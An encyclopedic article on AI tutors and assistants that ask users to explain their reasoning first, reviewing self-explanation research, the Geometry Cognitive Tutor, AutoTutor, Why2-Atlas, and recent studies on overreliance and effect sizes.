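# AI assistants that ask users to explain their reasoning before answering

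## What it means for an assistant to ask for the user's reasoning first

Some AI assistants ask the user for an attempt, a reason or an explanation before giving an answer or letting the user act on one. School tutoring programs did this in the 1990s, and some chatbots, programming tools and decision aids do it now. Designers hope that people who have to think first will learn more or catch more of the assistant's mistakes. The practice also takes time and irritates people, so designers need to work out when it is worth using.

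Suppose a student asks an assistant to "solve 3x + 5 = 20". One assistant replies that x is 5, perhaps with the working. Another gives a hint, which is part of the solution, by suggesting that the student get rid of the 5 first. A third asks what the student would do first and why that step is allowed. This third reply reveals almost none of the algebra. It is a self-explanation prompt, which asks learners to work out and state for themselves why a step, fact or answer is right.

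Ordinary chatbots seldom ask users for their reasoning first. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, sorted 14,637 replies that 203 students received from a chatbot during a university course on AI in 2024 and 2025. The model, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed only to be a helpful assistant. It gave a complete solution in 55% of replies and explained an approach in another 40%. It asked the student to reason or try in 2%, and gave only a hint in 0.3%. The automatic classifier used to sort the replies agreed with human labels only three times in four, but most of its errors were confusions between solving and explaining. The figures come from an older model and a single course, so they are only a baseline for an assistant without special instructions.

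There is no sharp line between hints and requests for reasoning. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes eight levels of help, from encouragement to the full solution, and ranks a leading question about the next step as more help than a pointer to the relevant concept. That seems right, because a question like "What happens if you subtract 5 from both sides?" gives away the step. Socratic tutoring, which leads a learner to an answer through a series of questions, usually includes both leading questions and requests for reasoning. The relevant questions here are those the user cannot answer without supplying some reasoning.

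### Clarifying questions, machine explanations and plain delays

An assistant may also ask a question because the request was vague. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a company's operating loss carryforward from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. The assistant needs to know which year the user means, and the user can answer in one word without thinking about accounting.

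*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions made people less careful about checking an assistant's recommendations. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday choices, such as buying earbuds or fitting a smart lock. Two of every three recommendations contained a planted mistake, which broke a requirement that stayed on the screen beside the chat. People who first answered two clarifying questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, against 39% among people who went straight to the recommendation. They also accepted more of the sound ones (76% against 61%) and spent less time reading each reply (55 seconds against 81). Those who answered questions missed mistakes more often in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered than in other parts. The questions also let the assistant match its reply to each person's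 preferences, so some of the extra acceptance may come from a better fit.

When an AI explains its own reasoning, the user reads reasons instead of producing them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) makes this distinction among remedies for overreliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Some designs get people to weigh the evidence themselves, while others try to make the system easier to understand. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested designs of the second kind on exam problems that were too hard for most of the participants, with half of the AI's answers wrong. A written argument for the AI's answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers, worked out from the published rates, rose from about 54% to 58%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade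 without informing, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a four-point difference with 25 people per group. Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers, about 47%. None of these designs required participants to give their own reasons.

Answer-withholding is an assistant's policy of not stating the answer, or not stating it yet. An assistant can do this without asking the user for anything. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six deliberately awkward chatbots and had 24 people write short paragraphs with each. Timer Lockout showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time, and Hold Reveal blurred it unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. Neither required users to think, but User Echo made them write their own tentative response before the model replied, and Elenchus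 answered only with questions.

All six versions took longer and felt like more work than an ordinary chatbot. Frustration rose least with User Echo, by 2.3 points on a workload questionnaire, compared with 7.5 for Timer Lockout, so people seem to mind being asked for a draft less than being locked out. But User Echo was also the only version that did not improve people's memory of what they had written, while Elenchus improved it most. The evidence is limited, with 24 participants and paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, but asking for a draft evidently does not guarantee deeper involvement.

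### What a designer has to decide

A designer who wants the user's reasoning must choose when to ask for it. The assistant can ask before giving any help, as User Echo does. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes another example, ArtBot, a program for discussing artworks whose users have to contribute their own thoughts before they get further support. The assistant can also ask after a mistake. *Critical Inker* (2026) presents a writing assistant that looks for logical errors in a draft and then questions the writer about one argument at a time. Or the assistant can ask before the user uses the AI's output. The programming tools Chen and Gero mention make learners explain or trace AI-written code before using it.

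The effect of asking for the user's reasoning depends on when the assistant asks. If it asks before giving any help, its suggestions haven't yet influenced the user's thinking, though a beginner may have nothing to say. If it asks after a mistake, the question can focus on that mistake. If it asks just before the user uses work done by another person or a machine, the user has to reconstruct the reasons behind that work.

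Designers also differ in whether they ask for an attempt, a reason for one step or a full explanation. The form of the reply can matter as much as its length. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Eason Chen, June 2026) reports an experiment in which 92 people practised calculus for an hour. Some explained their steps in their own words and got feedback from a language model, some picked explanations from a menu, and some only solved problems. On later questions of an unfamiliar type, those who wrote their own explanations did better than those who only solved problems, while those who used the menu showed no detectable advantage. Since only the first group had the AI feedback, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of writing from the benefit of the feedback.

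Designers also choose whether the assistant checks the user's reply. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots, Think Multiplier, required prompts of at least 20 words and rejected simple repetition. One participant padded prompts with strings of single letters, and another pasted the model's earlier text back in. Eason Chen's calculus program was harder to fool. It graded each explanation on a four-level scale, showed the result in red, yellow or green, and supplied a correction after two poor attempts in a row. A check like this makes it possible to build an explanation gate, a block that lifts only when the user gives an adequate explanation. However, a grader that misjudges a good explanation will hold up a user who did understand.

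Finally, assistants differ in whether they let users skip the question. If skipping is easy, the people in the greatest hurry will skip, and they may be the ones who most needed to stop and think. An assistant that doesn't allow skipping can be accused of paternalism, because it steers people for their own good, possibly without their consent.

### Why explaining might help, and why it might not

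Asked to explain the first step in solving the earlier equation, 3x + 5 = 20, a student might say that you move the 5 across and change its sign. That gives 3x = 15, which is correct, but applying the same rule to the 3 gives x = 12, which is wrong. The first line of working looks fine, so only the student's stated reason reveals the problem. Explaining can therefore expose a gap to both the student and the tutor. It can also connect the step to a principle, in this case that doing the same thing to both sides keeps them equal, which works for equations that the sign rule gets wrong. The student also has to recall that principle, which is practice for recalling it later.

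Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, observed the first of these effects when adults played Othello end-game positions with help from a chat assistant. One player proposed a move and added that White could not take the corner afterwards. The assistant pointed out a line along the diagonal, and the player admitted not realising that diagonals counted. If the player had only asked for the best move, the assistant would have given it without correcting the misconception.

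Asking for the user's reasoning is partly a way to assess what they understand. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains an AI tutor on simulated students, argues that the tutor knows the content but not the student's state, so what it says has to diagnose that state and change it at the same time.

The paper takes its title from the "assistance dilemma", the name that Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, gave in 2007 to the question of when to give a learner information and when to withhold it. Giving information is quick and prevents errors, while withholding it makes learners produce something themselves, which may teach them more or may leave them stuck. As *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) restates the dilemma, too much help and too little can both impair learning, and the best amount depends on the learner's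 state. For example, asking why a step is allowed won't help a student who has never seen an equation, and a student who has solved fifty of them hardly needs to be asked.

A flat rule against giving answers does not specify what the tutor should do when the student is still stuck after its first question. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* argues for giving more help the longer the student has been stuck.

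The value of explaining also depends on the kind of knowledge being learned. Eason Chen draws on a theory of instruction in which explaining suits material that learners need to understand, while routine skills improve with practice. Explaining takes time away from practice. In the calculus experiment, people who wrote explanations got through about 17 problems in the hour, against 59 for those who only solved problems. Their overall gains were nearly identical, at 9.3% and 9.4%, so explaining made up for the lost practice there, but it might not on a task that is mostly drill.

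### Learning and error-catching need different tests

Scores during AI-assisted practice can be a badly misleading measure of learning. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than those without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a milder case with logic puzzles, where people's speed while using AI overstated what they could do alone afterwards. A proper test of learning therefore takes the assistant away. The better tests also measure transfer, which is applying what one has learned to problems that differ from those practised.

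Li and colleagues had people play Othello with an assistant and then without it. Players who scored higher with help tended to score lower alone. One player asked little except where to move next, won narrowly with 33 of the 64 discs, and then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, lost the assisted round with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 alone. The second player called the assistant unhelpful, which is a reason to be wary of satisfaction ratings.

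Across the study, the more often players voiced their reasoning, the better they tended to do alone later (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the players chose whether to voice it, so attentive people may both talk through their moves and learn from them, in which case making everyone talk would achieve little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that assigns some people to explain can settle this, though they also cite a review of 64 studies in which prompting people to explain brought moderate gains on average.

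Error-catching should be measured differently, by the accuracy of the final decision when the user still has the AI's advice. That accuracy can improve even if the user learns nothing. For example, a doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may make a better decision in that case without becoming a better diagnostician.

Accuracy alone can hide how people used an AI's advice. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, someone who accepts every answer scores 80. Someone who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones also scores 80. The second person has halved their overreliance (accepting wrong advice) but introduced underreliance (rejecting right advice). Eason Chen counted the two errors separately in a study of 95 people who judged how tutors praise students. Written reasons from the AI reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. Experienced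 tutors did worse than novices when they had the AI's advice, because they often overruled it when it was correct. Cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves before they can accept advice, can reduce overreliance, but a study that counts only the wrong advice people rejected will miss any increase in underreliance.

### Reading an effect size

Researchers on learning usually report results as effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), because raw points on one test are hard to compare with points on another. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

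In Eason Chen's calculus experiment, people who wrote explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than people who only solved problems on questions about whether a problem gave enough information to be solved. The reported effect size is 0.44 SD, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move an average learner from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 67th. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research, calls this change of 17 percentile points the improvement index.

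That is a respectable gain, though the two groups still overlap heavily. A randomly chosen person who wrote explanations will outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62% of the time. The effect size also depends on how widely scores vary. Among learners whose scores spread half as widely, the same 11.9 points would count as 0.88 SD, so effect sizes from a selective university and a mixed classroom are not directly comparable. An effect size doesn't measure certainty either. The groups here had 28 and 29 people, and when Chen looked only at the multiple-choice part of the same questions, the effect shrank to 0.26 SD, small enough to be chance.

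## The Geometry Cognitive Tutor: students justify every step

Students rely heavily on worked examples, yet many who have studied one cannot solve a problem that differs from it only slightly. *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) attributes this partly to the examples, which show the steps of a solution without the reasons for them. In one example from a university physics textbook, a block hangs from a knot where three strings meet. The solution begins by treating the knot as the body on which the forces act, but doesn't explain why the knot is chosen over the block. A student who doesn't work out the reason won't know which body to choose in the next problem.

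Chi and her colleagues had eight people, none of whom had taken a university physics course, study three such examples and say what they understood after each line. According to the summary in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994), the four people who later did better on the problems averaged 82% and had offered about 15 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had offered about three. Psychologists call this link the self-explanation effect. It was only a correlation among eight people, and those who understood the physics better may simply have had more to say.

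The 1994 study therefore tested whether asking for explanations would produce the gain. Fourteen eighth-graders, aged about 13, read a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system and explained each sentence aloud, while ten others read the passage twice. After reading that the septum divides the heart in two and that each side pumps blood to a different place, one pupil concluded that the septum keeps the blood from mixing, which was not in the text. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 among those who reread. The gap was also about 10 points on the hardest questions (22.6 against 12.5), such as why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve, although Chi and colleagues call the difference there more dramatic.

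The two groups differed in more than whether they explained. The pupils who explained spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage, compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the others. At 22 places in the text, the experimenter also asked the first group what a particular part of the system was for, and pressed them when an answer was vague.

### Naming the theorem behind each answer

Software can ask every student in a school for a reason, without an experimenter beside each one. The Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that hundreds of American schools have used, already chose problems for each student, checked each step and gave hints on request. Its developers noticed that students often relied on appearances, for example by assuming that two angles were equal because they looked equal. Aleven, Koedinger and colleagues (1998), in *Combatting Shallow Learning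 in a Tutor for Geometry Problem Solving*, also found that students were better at giving numerical answers than reasons. Shallow reasoning could explain this gap, but so could difficulty remembering theorem names.

Suppose two straight lines cross and one of the four angles measures 70°. The student enters 70 for the opposite angle, and the program marks it correct. In the ordinary version of the tutor, the student then goes on to the next step. In the version with explanations, the student must also give the reason, so a student who entered 70 because the angles looked equal has to find a theorem that shows they are. Here the reason is that opposite angles at a crossing are equal, which American textbooks call the vertical angles theorem. The student can type the theorem's name or double-click it in a glossary of about 25 theorems, each with a full statement and a simple example. The program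 checks this answer too, and offers hints if the student wants them.

The program did not let students start the next problem until their reasons were right, so it was an early explanation gate, though not a hard one to pass. According to *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008), hints came in levels, and the last hint did everything short of entering the answer. A student in a hurry could presumably ask for hints until the theorem's name appeared, or try one glossary entry after another.

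Whether naming a theorem counts as self-explanation is also debatable. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) defines self-explanations as inferences that go beyond the given information, which excludes restating a text or reporting what one did. Choosing a theorem meets that definition if the student works out how the rule applies to the diagram, but not if the student is guessing from a list.

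The program asked for the reason only after the student had entered a correct value. This spared students from defending wrong answers, but they already knew they were right, so they had less need to check their thinking.

### Equal time, half the practice

Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*, compared the ordinary tutor with the version that required explanations in two classroom experiments. In both, students who explained their steps became better at giving reasons and did better on transfer problems than students who used the ordinary tutor. The ordinary tutor was a demanding comparison because earlier studies had found that Cognitive Tutors raised mathematics scores more than typical classroom teaching did.

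The groups spent comparable amounts of time only in the second experiment. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues list an effect of 1.31 SD for the first experiment and 0.61 SD for the second, enough to move an average student to about the 73rd percentile. Extra time may have inflated the first result, though two classroom experiments could also differ this much by chance.

Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe the second experiment in detail in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields more robust learning*. The students who explained their reasoning worked out only half as many angles as the others, because giving reasons took up much of their time. They then did just as well as the others on ordinary angle problems. Eason Chen's calculus experiment had a similar outcome.

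Students also had to give reasons for their answers on the test, and the group that had explained its steps did better at this. This result is weak on its own because only that group had practised giving reasons.

The more telling problems were ones that neither group had seen before, in which students had to recognise that an angle could not be worked out. For example, a diagram might show two lines that look parallel without any statement that they are. Students who know the theorem will notice that a condition is missing, instead of going by appearances and copying an angle from one line to the other. The students who had explained their steps improved more on these problems. Aleven and Koedinger conclude that these students had picked up less shallow procedural knowledge and had better connected what they saw in diagrams with the rules they could state.

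The data that Shih and colleagues reanalysed include 39 students who took both the first and the final test, 20 with the ordinary tutor and 19 with the explaining version. With groups this small, the margin of error on an effect of 0.61 SD is roughly 0.6 SD in either direction, although adjusting for students' earlier scores can narrow it.

Using the same data, Shih and colleagues estimated how long each student spent thinking about the final hints, which nearly gave the answer away. Students who thought about them for longer learned more, with correlations of 0.48 in the ordinary version and 0.41 in the version with explanations. This complicates the case for withholding answers, because a nearly complete answer may teach something to a student who stops to work out why it is right. But each correlation comes from fewer than 20 students, and more diligent students may both spend longer on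 hints and learn more. Among students who had to give reasons, time spent thinking about the hints did not detectably increase as they went on, so the explanations probably did not help by making students think longer about hints.

The experiments also did not test whether students kept asking themselves for reasons once the program no longer required them. Koedinger and colleagues measured what students learned about geometry.

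### Explaining in one's own words

A student can pick the right theorem from a glossary without being able to state it. A student who types "opposite angles are equal" has left out a condition, since the opposite angles of a four-sided figure often differ. Aleven, Koedinger and others therefore built versions of the tutor in which students typed explanations in their own words, and compared them with the glossary version.

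In the first attempt, in 2000, the program asked students for explanations but gave no feedback on them. Koedinger and colleagues report that students largely ignored the requests and wrote very few good explanations. In the 2004 follow-up, a dialogue system responded to the explanations students typed. Students who used it learned to give better explanations than those who picked theorems from the glossary. Their problem-solving and transfer were neither better nor worse, even though typing left them less time to solve problems.

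In this study, the glossary worked as well as typing for teaching students to solve unfamiliar problems, and it was far easier to program. Teachers who also want students to be able to state a theorem properly have a reason to prefer typing. Other comparisons are more favourable to typing. Albert Corbett and colleagues found that typed explanations with feedback slightly improved transfer in an algebra tutor. Chen's calculus results also favoured writing over a menu, though only the students who wrote got feedback.

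Feedback on explanations seems to matter more than having students type them. Students soon stopped trying when they got no feedback on poor explanations. Checking free text was hard for the software of the time, and developers of dialogue tutors in physics and computing had to solve the same problem. VibeCheck, a recent programming tool, uses a language model to judge explanations.

### What other experiments found

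The geometry results agree with the average result in a much larger body of research. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis that Bisra and colleagues first published in 2018, which combined 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports. Li and colleagues cited this review in their Othello study. Learners who received self-explanation prompts outscored those who did not by an average of 0.55 SD, which would move an average learner to about the 71st percentile. The review covers many subjects and age groups, and the comparison groups did various things instead of explaining.

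The average combines results that differ greatly between kinds of prompt. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, gives the results for each kind, and the table shows the main ones.

| What the prompt asked learners to do | Average effect (SD) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Say what a concept means | 0.87 | 13 |
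| Explain the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify a step or answer | 0.42 | 20 |
| Justify it for someone else | 0.43 | 8 |
| Comment on their own understanding | 0.19 | 3 |

The low figure in the last row makes sense because, as the British Psychological Society points out in its digest of the review, learners who comment on their own understanding are not making connections within the material. It is therefore probably less useful for an assistant to ask "Do you understand this step?" than to ask why the step is allowed.

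The geometry tutor belongs in the third row, since it asked students to justify their answers. Its students were also solving problems, and prompts had a smaller average effect during problem-solving (0.48 SD) than when students read a text (0.79 SD). Even so, the equal-time experiment in geometry found a larger effect than the average for either justification prompts or problem-solving. The studies behind these averages also differed in subject, age group and test, so the averages can't show that swapping one kind of prompt for another would change the result.

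Choosing an explanation from a menu can evidently work, and there is too little evidence to say that it usually works less well than writing one. Clearing House Unterricht lists an average effect of only 0.24 SD for multiple-choice explanations and 0.90 SD for filling in blanks, but each average comes from two effect sizes. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, who looked only at mathematics, found larger immediate effects when learners had help in explaining well, either through training beforehand or through a structured reply, such as a list to choose from. In two experiments on probability by Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, structured replies produced gains of 0.45 to 0.81 SD with comparable study time.

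Bisra also tested the wording of prompts in an online experiment, in which 126 people read passages and answered questions about them. Some received general prompts that could accompany any text, some received prompts about particular points, and some received none. The group with general prompts did best on short-answer questions, possibly because a question about one point draws attention away from the others. If so, an assistant that asks about one step could draw the user's attention away from the step they misunderstand.

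### Thinner evidence in classrooms and after a delay

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues are more cautious about self-explanation than Bisra. In mathematics, they found that prompts to self-explain led to small to moderate gains in solving practised kinds of problem, understanding concepts and transfer when students were tested the same day. They found much less evidence that prompts reliably help in classrooms or that the gains last.

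The effect of self-explanation may depend a lot on the setting. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis trained undergraduates to explain mathematical proofs to themselves as they read. The effects were 0.98 and 1.17 SD in two experiments outside the classroom, but 0.41 and 0.35 SD in a third, carried out in a classroom. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues list two other classroom experiments in which students with prompts did worse than students without them. The losses were 0.30 and 0.69 SD on two measures in Große and Renkl's experiment on probability, and 0.29 SD in Broers and Imbos's experiment on statistics.

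The geometry experiments are more valuable than their size suggests because they took place in real classes with software that schools already used. But they aren't enough to support a general claim about classrooms, particularly since the program checked every reason students gave, while many other prompts to explain come with no feedback.

A few studies did find lasting gains. In one from 2006, Rittle-Johnson taught children to solve problems such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __, which many get wrong because they think the equals sign means "work out the total". Children who had to explain why a solution was good did better on both familiar and new problems, immediately and two weeks later, but not on a separate test of what the equals sign means. Most of their explanations described what to do, and few gave a reason it worked.

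### Could extra study time explain the gains?

Explaining takes time, and people usually learn more when they study for longer. In the 1994 study, in which pupils read about the circulatory system, those who explained spent almost twice as long on the text, so an unknown share of their advantage may come from the extra hour. The other pupils reread the text, which is a fairly weak way to study and so is easier to outperform.

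In the second geometry experiment, the students who explained their steps did better on unfamiliar problems without spending more time, so extra time can't explain their advantage. Similarly, in the wider mathematics research, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found that the immediate effects of explaining did not vary with whether the groups had spent comparable time. This comparison is rough because they had to judge time from the description of the procedure when a study did not report it.

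In the most direct test, in 2013, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson compared children who explained with children who solved the same number of problems without explaining, and with children who solved extra problems to fill the same amount of time. Explaining had clear benefits over solving the same number of problems. Its benefits over extra practice were smaller and appeared on only some parts of the assessment, mainly knowledge of how equations are built and transfer to new problems.

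Extra time therefore probably explains part of the gain in many studies, but little or none of it in the geometry tutor. A designer should also compare a prompt to explain with other uses of the same time. The prompt will probably help more than rereading, but it may help more than well-chosen practice problems only on questions that need understanding.

### When explaining does harm

Explaining encourages people to look for a general rule. This is useful when the rule holds, but in 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that prompts to explain can make learners overgeneralise when a pattern has exceptions. For example, a child might reasonably explain "walked" and "jumped" by saying that "-ed" puts a verb in the past, and then say "goed". Memorising each verb would avoid that mistake. Geometry is unusually safe from this problem because a theorem has no exceptions once its conditions are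 met.

A prompt can also improve one kind of knowledge while weakening another. In Berthold and Renkl's study of probability, prompted students gained 0.84 SD on one measure and lost 0.21 SD on another. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues advise teachers to design prompts that don't distract from other important content. They also recommend having learners explain correct material, or why a common mistake is wrong. If an assistant instead asks users to defend whatever they have just said, they may fluently defend an error.

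Beginners often don't know enough to explain anything. In a 2009 study by Matthews and Rittle-Johnson, children gave better explanations if they had first been taught what the equals sign means than if they had been taught only a procedure. But when all the children learned the concept first, prompting them to explain didn't help them further, and a later study found the same. The lesson had apparently already taught the connections that the children would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

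That leaves designers with the awkward task of aiming prompts at learners who know enough to explain but haven't already learned what they need from a good lesson. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suspect that more learners fall into this group when children can't easily invent the procedure once they grasp the concept, as with dividing fractions, because a lesson on the concept is unlikely to be enough.

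The geometry tutor asked every student for a reason at every step, however much the student already knew. Some later systems chose their prompts based on what each student seemed to understand, and one of them improved learning. But Koedinger and colleagues thought it was too early to say which kinds of adaptation worked.

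## AutoTutor and Why2-Atlas: questioning compared with reading

The geometry tutor asked students to justify single steps and accepted the name of a theorem as an answer. Around 2000, researchers at the universities of Memphis and Pittsburgh were building programs that asked students for a whole explanation in their own words and then questioned them about what was missing. The Memphis program, AutoTutor, had already taught computer literacy. For a joint project on physics, Memphis adapted AutoTutor and Pittsburgh built Why2-Atlas. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) compared both programs with human tutors and written lessons.

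The physics problems needed no calculation. In one, a light car and a massive truck collide head-on, and the student has to say which vehicle feels the greater force, which changes its motion more, and why. The two forces are equal, although many people think the truck exerts the greater one. The car's motion changes more because the car has less mass.

### Conversation without a language model

For each problem, the researchers listed in advance about five points a good explanation should contain and about five mistakes students were likely to make. Both programs only had to identify which of these the student's words resembled, and neither could interpret an arbitrary answer.

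AutoTutor used latent semantic analysis to judge whether a student had covered each expected point. This statistical method represents each text as a position in space, with texts of similar content close together. If the student's words were close enough to an expected point, the program counted it as covered. The method ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the truck pushes the car harder" from "the car pushes the truck harder". As a precaution, AutoTutor ended each problem with a question about one common mistake, chosen at random.

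When a student left out a point, AutoTutor tried to get the student to state it through a sequence of moves, which *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* lists as pump, hint, prompt and assert. A pump invites the student to say more. If that produced nothing useful in the collision problem, a hint might ask how the force on the car compares with the force on the truck. A prompt asks for a missing word, as in "the sizes of the two forces are...". If the prompt also failed, AutoTutor asserted the point itself.

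Why2-Atlas analysed the student's written explanation, picked one flaw and asked a prepared series of questions about it. The student then revised the explanation, and the program looked for another flaw. If the revision didn't fix the problem, the program showed the student a suitable passage to include.

VanLehn and colleagues print one of these dialogues, about the collision. The program asks whether the car exerts a force on the truck, and the student doesn't think so. It asks whether the car could dent the truck, which the student thinks unlikely. The program replies that a heavy enough car could dent a soft part of the truck, and would have to exert a force to do so. It then asks what physicists call such a pair of forces, and the student correctly answers "action–reaction". The program asks how the sizes of the forces compare, and the student says they are the same but in opposite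 directions. The program detects "same", ignores the rest and asks about the directions.

Students sometimes seemed to notice when the program misunderstood them like this, and stopped elaborating. The program also did most of the reasoning in this dialogue, so the student never had to work out why a dent implies a force.

Writing the expected points in advance also limited what such programs could teach. According to VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, software can check an essay on why the sky is blue for the necessary physics, but it can help only with the mechanics of writing in an essay on why the blues are popular, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument.

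### The same physics in questions and in prose

To make the comparison fair, the researchers turned the Why2-Atlas dialogues into short written lessons. Where the program asked which direction gravity pulls a pumpkin, the reading group read that gravity pulls it downwards. Students in this group first wrote their own explanation, then read the lessons, revised their explanation and saw a model answer. The comparison therefore tested the conversation that followed an attempt, not the value of making one.

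In the first experiment, 86 students who had taken or were taking college physics completed the training. Their average scores on the final multiple-choice test, adjusted for their earlier scores, were 79% for the readers, 78% with Why2-Atlas, 77% with a human tutor and 76% with AutoTutor. The readers finished in about an hour, while students who used either program took about three. The experiment had at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

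A later experiment with 62 similar students included a test after a week and questions that differed more from the practice problems. AutoTutor's students scored higher than the readers on 14 of 17 measures, though no single difference was reliable. This suggests a small advantage for AutoTutor, but its students trained for about 60 minutes, compared with 41 for the readers.

AutoTutor did far better when compared with passages from an ordinary physics textbook. Its students outscored the textbook readers by 1.02 SD, and the textbook readers did no better than students who received no instruction. A tutor's measured advantage can therefore be large or negligible depending on what the comparison group reads. The textbook passages were less coherent than the matched lessons and spent more time introducing principles than applying them. The textbook readers also wrote no explanations.

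To find out whether the writing mattered, the researchers added a group that read matched lessons, with the questions and model answers, but wrote nothing. These last two experiments involved 167 students who had never taken college physics and used simpler material written for them. The students who only read averaged 53% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 49% for those who read and wrote, 50% for those who used Why2-Atlas and 47% for those who used AutoTutor. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The Why2-Atlas students did beat those who read and wrote on a fill-in-the-blank test (54% against 45%), but not on the other two tests.

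Asking for an explanation first therefore had no detectable benefit in this case. Answering questions takes patience, and in notes to a later review, VanLehn suggests that students who only read may have learned so well because they finished sooner and were less tired. The experiments didn't test that idea.

### When the material was too hard

Conversation helped most when students without college physics used material written for people who had taken it. Among the 54 such students who completed one experiment, those who typed to a human tutor outscored readers of the matched lessons by 0.80 SD, and those who spoke to the tutor did so by 1.64 SD. The larger effect would move an average reader to about the 95th percentile.

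Questioning may not explain all of these gains. Students who spoke to the tutor spent 167 minutes on the training, compared with 85 for the readers. VanLehn and colleagues discount time as an explanation because their analysis found no significant difference between the groups' training times, but the published averages and spreads make a gap of this size very unlikely to be chance. A human tutor can also add explanations. For example, the lessons relied on readers being able to analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately but didn't teach them how, whereas a tutor could teach this to a novice who had never done it.

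Neither program took part in that experiment, and almost all the evidence that conversation helps learners with material that is too hard for them comes from human tutors. When 84 novices worked on a shorter set of the same difficult problems, divided among all four kinds of instruction, the groups did not differ reliably overall. Among the half with lower starting scores, students with a human tutor beat the readers by 0.69 SD, though this compares only nine students with eleven. In the same half, AutoTutor's students averaged 46%, the same as the readers, and Why2-Atlas's students averaged 59%, but there were only seven of them.

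VanLehn and colleagues explain the results with the "zone of proximal development", the range of material that a learner can handle with help but not alone. In their view, a tutor helps when material falls within that zone and adds nothing when the learner can already follow a good text. This explanation fits all seven experiments, but the researchers judged where each set of material fell after seeing the results. They also left human tutors out of the experiments with novice-level material, so those experiments show that the programs had little advantage over a suitable text, but not whether a human tutor would have had one.

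Still, how well the material suits the learner seems to matter more than whether it comes as questions or statements. A student who can't follow an explanation may need a tutor, but may also do well with a simpler one. Researchers have since compared a language-model tutor with written explanations.

### Why finer questioning did not keep adding benefit

Many researchers expected tutoring to work better the more closely the tutor followed the student's thinking. Suppose 40% of the apples in a basket have worms, 25% are rotten, and the two are independent. A student who has to find the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot multiplies 40% by 25% and gets 10%. The correct calculation is 40% times 75%, or 30%. Answer-based software marks only the final 10% as wrong. Step-based software can mark the line where the student wrote "worm and rot" instead of "worm and no rot". Substep-based software,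 such as AutoTutor or Why2-Atlas, can ask about the reasoning behind that line.

In 2011 VanLehn published a review of experiments on tutoring, which found that human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD over teaching the same content without tutoring. The common belief at the time was that answer-based software raised scores by 0.3 SD, more sophisticated tutoring software by 1.0 and human tutors by 2.0. The 2.0 figure came from a well-known 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. The table gives the review's main results as VanLehn listed them in a 2011 talk, *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*.

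| Comparison | Average effect (SD) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software against no tutoring | 0.31 | 165 |
| Step-based software against no tutoring | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based software against no tutoring | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human tutors against no tutoring | 0.79 | 10 |
| Substep-based against step-based software | 0.16 | 11 |
| Human tutors against step-based software | 0.21 | 10 |
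| Human tutors against substep-based software | −0.12 | 5 |

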